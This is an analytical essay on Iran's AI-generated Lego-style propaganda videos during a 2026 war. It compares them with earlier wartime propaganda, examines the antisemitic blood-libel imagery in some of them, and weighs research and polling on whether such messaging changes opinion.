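A joke about an American scandal works only if it sounds right to Americans. Hannah had private English lessons, watched *Gone with the Wind* five times and, according to a friend Pham interviewed, learned a lot from the BBC and the Voice of America. But Ken Watkins, a former marine medic, told Don North that although she used American English and hip expressions, she "really didn't speak our language".

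The leaflet writers had more trouble with English. They asked soldiers "What must yeu do to restore an early peace?", addressed some of them as "Negro armymen", and wrote that a deserter had decided "the far well to the troops".

Borrowed songs were easier to get right, though they could backfire. Hannah's station played "We Gotta Get Out of This Place", which Armed Forces Radio had banned, according to Don North. In Hanoi, guards played her programmes in the cells of American prisoners. When she played Petula Clark's "Downtown", presumably to make the men homesick, the prisoners danced and yelled for an hour.

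Other governments had used native speakers. William Joyce sounded English because he had grown up partly in England. Soldiers used the name "Tokyo Rose" for several women on Japanese radio, and the best known, Iva Toguri, came from Los Angeles. In the part of his essay hosted by the veterans' site AFVN Vets, North calls Tokyo Rose "folksy" and Hannah friendly but formal. Native-speaking broadcasters were rare and took a serious risk. Britain hanged Joyce for treason in 1946. The United States imprisoned Toguri, and President Gerald Ford pardoned her in 1977.

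The propaganda scholar Emma Briant thinks AI has removed much of this difficulty. She told the BBC that the tools were trained largely on Western data, so they are ideal for making the "culturally appropriate" content that authoritarian governments trying to reach the West used to lack. She is surely right about the language. Any current chatbot would have corrected the leaflets in seconds, and a music generator can produce a rap in a convincing American voice. Her point is harder to test for the jokes, because the studio hasn't published its prompts. A model might have suggested the taco, or someone in Tehran who reads American social media might have thought of it.

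Lego also helps because viewers need no English to recognise it. 404 Media contrasts Lego with the White House's gaming memes, which make sense mainly to people who know the games. The Middle East Institute adds that the rap and the jokes contradict the usual foreign image of Iran as a joyless theocracy.

China and Russia had already used Lego-style propaganda for different purposes. In China's 2020 film about Covid-19, a Lego-like terracotta warrior warns about the virus and a Statue of Liberty dismisses the warnings. The film uses ridicule, as does most of Explosive Media's work. The fake funeral sets that Russian propagandists circulated in Moldova were closer to a threat. They put coffins in a children's toy, presumably to suggest that voting for the pro-European government would lead to war. Explosive Media's cartoons combine ridicule and threat, with jokes about Trump next to dead children.

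### Netanyahu and the blood

In one of the studio's videos, Netanyahu drinks blood. When the BBC raised allegations of antisemitism, Mr Explosive answered, "Our videos are not antisemitic; our videos are anti-Zionist." He said the blood showed the atrocities Netanyahu had committed.

The Jerusalem Post rejects this and finds antisemitic tropes in most of the videos, though it gives no count. The pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting makes the same charge, as does Tikvah's essay *Anti-Semitism as Information Warfare* (2026). Critics of the war also see antisemitism in the videos. Atherton finds "a cartoonish antisemitism" in the way they explain ordinary hawkish politics as a supernatural evil.

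Part of the studio's reply is sound. Netanyahu is a politician at war, and people can condemn his conduct, or oppose Zionism, without hating Jews. Artists have also used blood imagery to attack leaders who weren't Jewish, as in the British pond of blood and a 1944 Soviet poster that showed Hitler as a vampire. The University of Nottingham's *To the Judgement of the whole world* traces the vampire image to Eastern European folklore.

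Unlike the vampire poster of Hitler, an image of a Jew drinking blood recalls a centuries-old accusation against a whole people. In twelfth-century England, Christians began accusing Jews of murdering Christian children, and accusers elsewhere in Europe later added that Jews used the blood in rituals. This "blood libel" led to executions and massacres over several centuries, and the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* revived it in 1934. Iranians have used it too. In Shiraz in 1910, a rumour that Jews had killed a Muslim girl set off an attack on the Jewish quarter, and twelve Jews died.

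Other scenes make the innocent reading harder to accept. The studio links murdered children to Epstein, who was Jewish, and to a circle of supposed cannibals. Another video ends with Trump planting an Israeli flag on the dome of the Capitol. The flag suggests that Israel rules America. That is much closer to the old story of secret Jewish power than an argument that Netanyahu talked Trump into the war would be, since that would be a claim about two politicians, which journalists could investigate.

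German propagandists used a similar message in a January 1945 leaflet for American soldiers, which Friedman describes. They claimed that Jews at home, whom they referred to with a slur, expected "every Joe to do his duty". Three months earlier, they had issued an almost identical leaflet with Black civilians as the villains.

Mr Explosive may sincerely believe that he is attacking only a government, but the picture repeats the libel whatever he meant by it. The British artist of 1941 showed Hitler standing in blood, and the studio's defence would be much stronger if it had drawn Netanyahu that way.

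## Whether wartime propaganda changes what people think and do

People can watch or hear propaganda without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. Many of Lord Haw-Haw's British listeners said they tuned in to laugh at him. People can also act on a message they only partly believe. A German soldier who crossed the lines with an Allied safe-conduct pass had to trust its promise of decent treatment but could still think the Allies were wrong about everything else.

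View counts for the Lego-style videos cover only the watching. Researchers have looked more closely at belief and behaviour in some earlier wars.

### German prisoners

The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz had worked for the Allied psychological warfare staff. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), they tried to explain why German soldiers kept fighting when they had plainly lost. They drew on interrogations near the front, longer interviews in the rear, regular opinion polls of prisoners, and captured documents.

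They concluded that a soldier fought mainly for his "primary group", the few men he ate, slept and fought beside. Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016) quotes their judgement that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent". As long as his squad held together and its leaders looked after it, a leaflet about Hitler's crimes gave a soldier little reason to abandon his friends. Leaflets about his own survival were more persuasive. Prisoners remembered promises of good treatment far more often than political attacks, and the promises worked best on men whose units were already breaking up.

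The two sociologists had worked for the side that dropped the leaflets, so they had no obvious reason to understate the leaflets' effect. But they could interview only soldiers the Allies had captured, and prisoners might well have played down their Nazi beliefs to their captors. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed primary groups very quickly, yet the survivors fought on. He gave more weight to ideology and brutal discipline. Another excerpt from Library of Social Science likewise stresses how strongly the Nazi idea of a national community appealed to people who thought they had seen it in the trenches of the First World War. Whether soldiers fought on out of loyalty to their friends or out of conviction, a leaflet could do little to change their minds.

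### Surrender in the desert

After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military questioned Iraqi prisoners about its messages. According to the most widely quoted figures, 98 per cent had seen a leaflet, 88 per cent believed what they read and 70 per cent said it influenced their decision to surrender. The corresponding figures for radio were 58, 46 and 34 per cent.

These numbers have changed meaning as writers repeated them. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* reports that 80 per cent of the prisoners who heard the radio broadcasts followed the instructions. That figure seems to come from the share of listeners who believed the broadcasts (46 out of 58, or 79 per cent). Only 59 per cent said the radio influenced their surrender. Psywarrior also reports that 44 per cent of the Iraqi military deserted and nearly 87,000 soldiers gave themselves up. *PSYOP in Desert Shield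 Storm and Urban Freedom*, an American military account, attributes all of those desertions to the leaflets and broadcasts, which it says "persuaded" the 44 per cent to desert.

The Iraqis had other reasons to leave. Coalition aircraft bombed them for more than five weeks before the ground attack and cut their supply roads, so many men at the front were short of food and water. A hungry soldier who has seen his unit's tanks destroyed may surrender without any leaflet. The bombs and leaflets also arrived together, often by design, so their effects are very hard to separate.

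Psywarrior emphasizes that most of the men who surrendered were carrying leaflets, but they may have picked them up after deciding to surrender, because a leaflet might stop an American from shooting them. The survey also left out everyone who read a leaflet and did not surrender. If nearly the whole army saw one, as the 98 per cent figure suggests, there was no comparable group of soldiers who had not.

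Colonel Layton Dunbar, who commanded the American psychological operations group, told The Independent that the leaflets were "extremely effective", but he was judging his own unit's work. *USAF Psychological Operations, 1990-2003* (Haulman, 2003), an official Air Force history, makes the more defensible claim that leaflets and broadcasts persuaded troops "in conjunction with air strikes".

Other wars also suggest that the fighting mattered more than propaganda. *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars*, a study by Stephen Hosmer of RAND, attributes most enemy surrenders in Korea to military pressure and finds that they stopped when the pressure did. Hosmer says defections in Vietnam were few partly because troops had enough food and were not under sustained attack. Fear alone was not enough to make troops surrender. An author quoted in Psywarrior's *Leaflets of Operation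 Desert Shield* notes that B-52 raids terrified the Viet Cong, who still rarely surrendered.

The 1991 leaflets probably helped frightened soldiers surrender by telling them how to do it and that they would survive, which may have saved lives on both sides. This is a smaller achievement than making soldiers want to surrender. It is also a poor guide to the effect of the Lego-style videos, because American voters weren't hungry or being bombed when they watched them.

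### Radio behind the hills

For Rwanda, unlike Kuwait, a researcher could compare people who were exposed to the propaganda with similar people who weren't. In the 1994 genocide, Hutu extremists led the killing of at least 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM, whose owners had ties to hardliners in the regime, encouraged the killing in its broadcasts.

RTLM broadcast on FM, which works best with a clear path between transmitter and receiver. Because Rwanda is hilly, two villages at the same distance from a transmitter could have very different reception. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how well each village could receive RTLM, then compared how many people in villages with better and worse reception were later prosecuted for genocide crimes, allowing for other differences such as altitude and distance from the transmitter. Good Authority's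 *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* reprints the abstract of an earlier version, which describes the method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people joined the killing in a village with good radio reception and 50 joined in a similar village where a hill blocked the signal. If the hill affected nothing else, the broadcasts account for the extra ten. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people across the country to take part, accounting for roughly 10 per cent of the violence. This implies that about 460,000 others would have taken part without the station.

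Yanagizawa-Drott found that militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception, and that this spillover caused more of the violence than direct exposure did. Counting listeners would therefore miss people who were influenced without hearing the broadcasts.

The method assumes that hills affected the killing only through radio reception. But a hill can also hide a village from the road or slow down a militia. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for terrain, but he may have missed some differences.

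The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical view seven years earlier, in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He rejected the common belief that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide, and he had several grounds:

- Many rural families had no radio, and RTLM's signal did not reach the whole country.
- The places and dates of the killing did not fit the pattern one would expect if broadcasts had set it off.
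- Much of the most explicit incitement went out after the killing had begun.
- In interviews, perpetrators mostly described neighbours and local officials who had recruited them face to face.

The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?* quotes his conclusion that radio had at worst a "second-order impact". In the 2019 version of *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, he accepts that radio had "marginal and conditional effects" and says the station instigated some attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

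The two scholars disagree less than it first appears. If radio accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, it was not the main cause, but 51,000 people is too many to call marginal. Gordon Danning of FIRE, an American free-speech group, later went further, arguing that good reception is a poor measure of who listened. He also found that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages held back from the analysis. The first objection is serious, but the second is weaker because a real but small effect can be hard to detect when many other things made one village more violent than another. FIRE also campaigns against restrictions on speech, so it has a stake in the answer.

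RTLM's listeners lived among militias and officials who were ready to organise them. An American who becomes angry about the war after watching a cartoon can vote, protest or complain to a senator, but no militia or official is waiting to organise him.

### Experiments with AI

Since 2024 researchers have run large experiments on whether AI can change political opinions, most of them with chatbots. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale of support. This doesn't mean that 3.9 per cent of them switched sides. PsyPost reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later, which would be a little over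 one point.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* points out that the chatbots' effect is larger than campaigners usually get from video adverts. But unlike a cartoon, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, their persuasive power fell by more than half. A Lego-style video has room for only a chorus and a few slogans, and some of its claims are wrong.

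Conventional political adverts are closer to the cartoons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an analysis of 59 randomised experiments by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, who tested mostly video adverts from the 2016 US presidential race. An advert moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points on average, and the effect was small regardless of the message or the viewer.

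Few experiments have tested AI-made video. In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), political scientists presented an international-relations scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI images, a long plain text or a short text. The video didn't produce the strongest emotional response, although they had expected it to. In *Beyond textual disinformation* (2026), Hameleers and van der Meer tested false claims about the missing airliner MH370 and the war in Ukraine on 982 Americans. Hameleers found that real footage with a misleading context could persuade people more than AI-made still pictures. The fieldwork was done in December 2023, when AI-made pictures were much worse than they are now.

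*Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content*, a press release in Washington City Paper, describes an experiment that found no statistically significant difference between deepfakes and authentic videos. This suggests that AI footage can influence voters about as much as real footage, though the effect of both may be small.

An experiment on deepfakes of politicians may be the most relevant to cartoons. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, the videos damaged a politician's reputation even among viewers who realised they were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the damage. Most of the bad feeling had gone by the end of a week, though. A Lego cartoon of Trump might lower viewers' opinion of him in the same way, even though they know it isn't real.

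Telling people that AI made a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written policy arguments shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and an AI label made no significant difference. The topics were domestic policies that many people have no firm views on. A foreign government's video about a war might meet more resistance.

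### From the laboratory to the feed

Participants in these experiments are paid for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) required them to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, while someone on TikTok can leave after one. That study compared chatbots with short videos of human speakers, as did *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Both measured opinions immediately afterwards, as did *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), one of the largest chatbot studies. Some of the change in opinion may have worn off a week later.

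An experimenter also chooses who sees the message. On a social media feed, people who dislike Trump are more likely to finish a video that mocks him, and the software then shows them more videos like it. These videos probably change their views less than they would change those of a random sample.

Laboratory experiments probably overstate the effect of one passing view, but they could understate the effect on a devoted fan. Participants usually see a message once, whereas a fan of Explosive Media may watch ten videos, have a song stuck in his head for days and hear about the next video from a friend. Small effects could add up, and none of the experiments here reproduces that repeated exposure.

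People's opinions also do not reliably predict their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on real political behaviour, in experiments that included a petition. According to its literature review, a treatment's effects on attitudes do not always match its effects on behaviour. A video could lead someone who already opposes the war to join a protest, even if it changes nobody's opinion of the war.

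### What American polls can show

No published poll or experiment seems to have measured the effect of the Lego-style videos. *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press article from 9 April, reported that pro-Iran memes were getting millions of views, "though it's not clear how much influence they have had".

General polls about the war are a poor substitute, mainly because Americans disliked it from the start. A week before it began, 49 per cent opposed attacking Iran and 27 per cent supported it, according to YouGov's *Few Americans support USA military action against Iran* (2026). Marist Poll's *War with Iran, March 2026* (2026) is the most useful baseline because its interviewers finished on 4 March, three days before the studio's first English Lego-style video. In that poll, 56 per cent opposed the military action and 54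 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran. PBS's *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* reports that support had been fairly steady since January.

*Americans Broadly Disapprove of U.S. Military Action in Iran* (Shepard and Daniller, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict. 404 Media mentions that figure while arguing that Iran's videos were "resonating" with Americans. But the figure isn't evidence that the videos worked, because most of the opposition predated them. It isn't a clean baseline either, because Pew ran the survey from 16 to 22 March, when the videos had been out for at least nine days.

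Pew asked again from 20 to 26 April, after the videos had spread around the world. Pew Research Center's *Americans remain critical of Trump administration’s approach to Iran* (2026) reports that disapproval was 62 per cent and the share who called the war the wrong decision was still 59 per cent. The share who thought the war was going badly rose from 45 per cent in March to 51 per cent. Marist Poll found a clearer change on Trump's handling of Iran, with disapproval up from 54 to 60 per cent by the end of April. Most of that rise may have come in the first half of March, before Pew's first survey.

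Even if the videos and the disapproval had risen together, rising petrol prices and the deaths in the war could have caused the disapproval without the videos. AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) reports that in July, 64 per cent of Americans said the war had not been worth fighting, and most said the cost of petrol was causing them stress.

The same problem affects the videos' main theme. Raw Story's *Stunning poll reveals what Americans think of Trump's Iran war* (2026) reports a March poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which a majority believed that Trump had attacked Iran at least partly to distract from the Epstein scandal. The cartoons made that accusation too, but Americans were already joking about "Operation Epstein Fury".

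### How many minds?

The table shows how many people a small effect would turn against the war, starting from Global Affairs Canada's minimum audience of 83 million. The persuasion rates are invented. Each is the share of viewers who turn against the war because of the videos, minus the share whom the videos annoy into supporting it. The second row uses an audience of 28 million, in case the 83 million were views rather than people.

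| Assumed audience | 0.1% change their minds | 1% change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| 83 million people | 83,000 | 830,000 |
| 28 million people | 28,000 | 280,000 |

The higher rate is a little above the average effect of an American campaign advert on vote choice, so it is not absurd, but the effect would have to last. Even if all 83 million had been American adults, 830,000 converts would be about 0.3 per cent of the adult population, too small a change for a poll of a few thousand people to detect. The flat Pew figures are therefore evidence against a very large effect on American opinion, but they can't show whether hundreds of thousands of people changed their minds or none did.

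### The case that they worked

The most concrete evidence of influence comes from American diplomats. In mid-April, POLITICO obtained State Department cables about Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia. According to AllSides' *Diplomatic cables show Iran war is damaging US on multiple fronts* (2026), the diplomats' main warning was that the war was harming America's reputation, especially among Muslims. They described a fast Iranian campaign of bots, memes and social media networks, according to Aaj News' *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally* (2026). In Bahrain, people increasingly believed that Washington had put Israel's security ahead of theirs. In Azerbaijan, news coverage had become more hostile, and in Indonesia, Iran was appealing to religious solidarity.

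The diplomats knew these countries well, and it was awkward for them to report that their own side was losing. But they were describing Iran's whole campaign, and the summaries do not single out the Lego-style videos. Bahrainis were also under Iranian attack while hosting an American fleet, which could by itself make people question the arrangement. The embassies also had a reason to stress the threat, because they could mostly share only messages that headquarters had approved and wanted more freedom to respond.

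Lawrence Cline, a retired US military intelligence officer, calls Iran's online messaging "apparently effective" in Small Wars Journal. He treats the cables as a sign of its potential effect abroad but offers no measurement of his own. Jessica Brandt, who used to lead the US intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence, is more careful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* (2026). She warns that reach does not necessarily mean persuasion. Official Iranian accounts on X, she reports, received about 900 million views in the first fifty days of the war, and more than thirty times the engagement of the previous fifty days. She concludes that Iran's approach is "working", but her figures measure only the attention it received.

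The studio claims in a rap quoted by The Conversation: "Our inbox is flooded with Americans saying they don't watch the news." If that were true, the videos would be reaching the people most open to persuasion, since someone who hasn't followed a war may not have a firm opinion about it. But the claim is very weak evidence, because the studio is describing its own messages in its own propaganda.

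### Viewers who already agreed

Max Lesser thinks highly of the videos as propaganda, but his description of their intended audience suggests a limited effect on opinion about the war. He told RFE/RL that much of the messaging was designed for Americans who were already anti-war and anti-Trump. One video showed an Iranian man talking to an anti-Trump liberal in Portland, and others referred to Black Lives Matter and used rainbow imagery, although Iran's government persecutes gay people. Brandt also describes Iran as exploiting divisions that were already deep.

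If Lesser is right about the audience, the videos had few people left to persuade. Shepard and Daniller found that in March, 90 per cent of Democrats and people who leaned towards them disapproved of Trump's handling of the war, and 9 per cent approved. Among Republicans, 69 per cent approved, so there were far more people to persuade, but Republicans are less likely to enjoy a video of Trump in tears. How many Republicans watched is unknown, because the platforms haven't published viewers' politics and nobody seems to have surveyed the viewers.

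Propaganda can still affect people who agree with it. Lesser thinks the videos make opponents of the war feel "emotionally aligned" with Iran, which is different from turning them against the war. An American could think the bombing was wrong in February and still regard Iran's government as a danger. The Marist poll of early March found that most Americans saw Iran as a threat, and just over four in ten as a major one. If the cartoons did change American opinion, the change might be easier to see in answers to that question than in Trump's approval rating, especially among people who had watched them.
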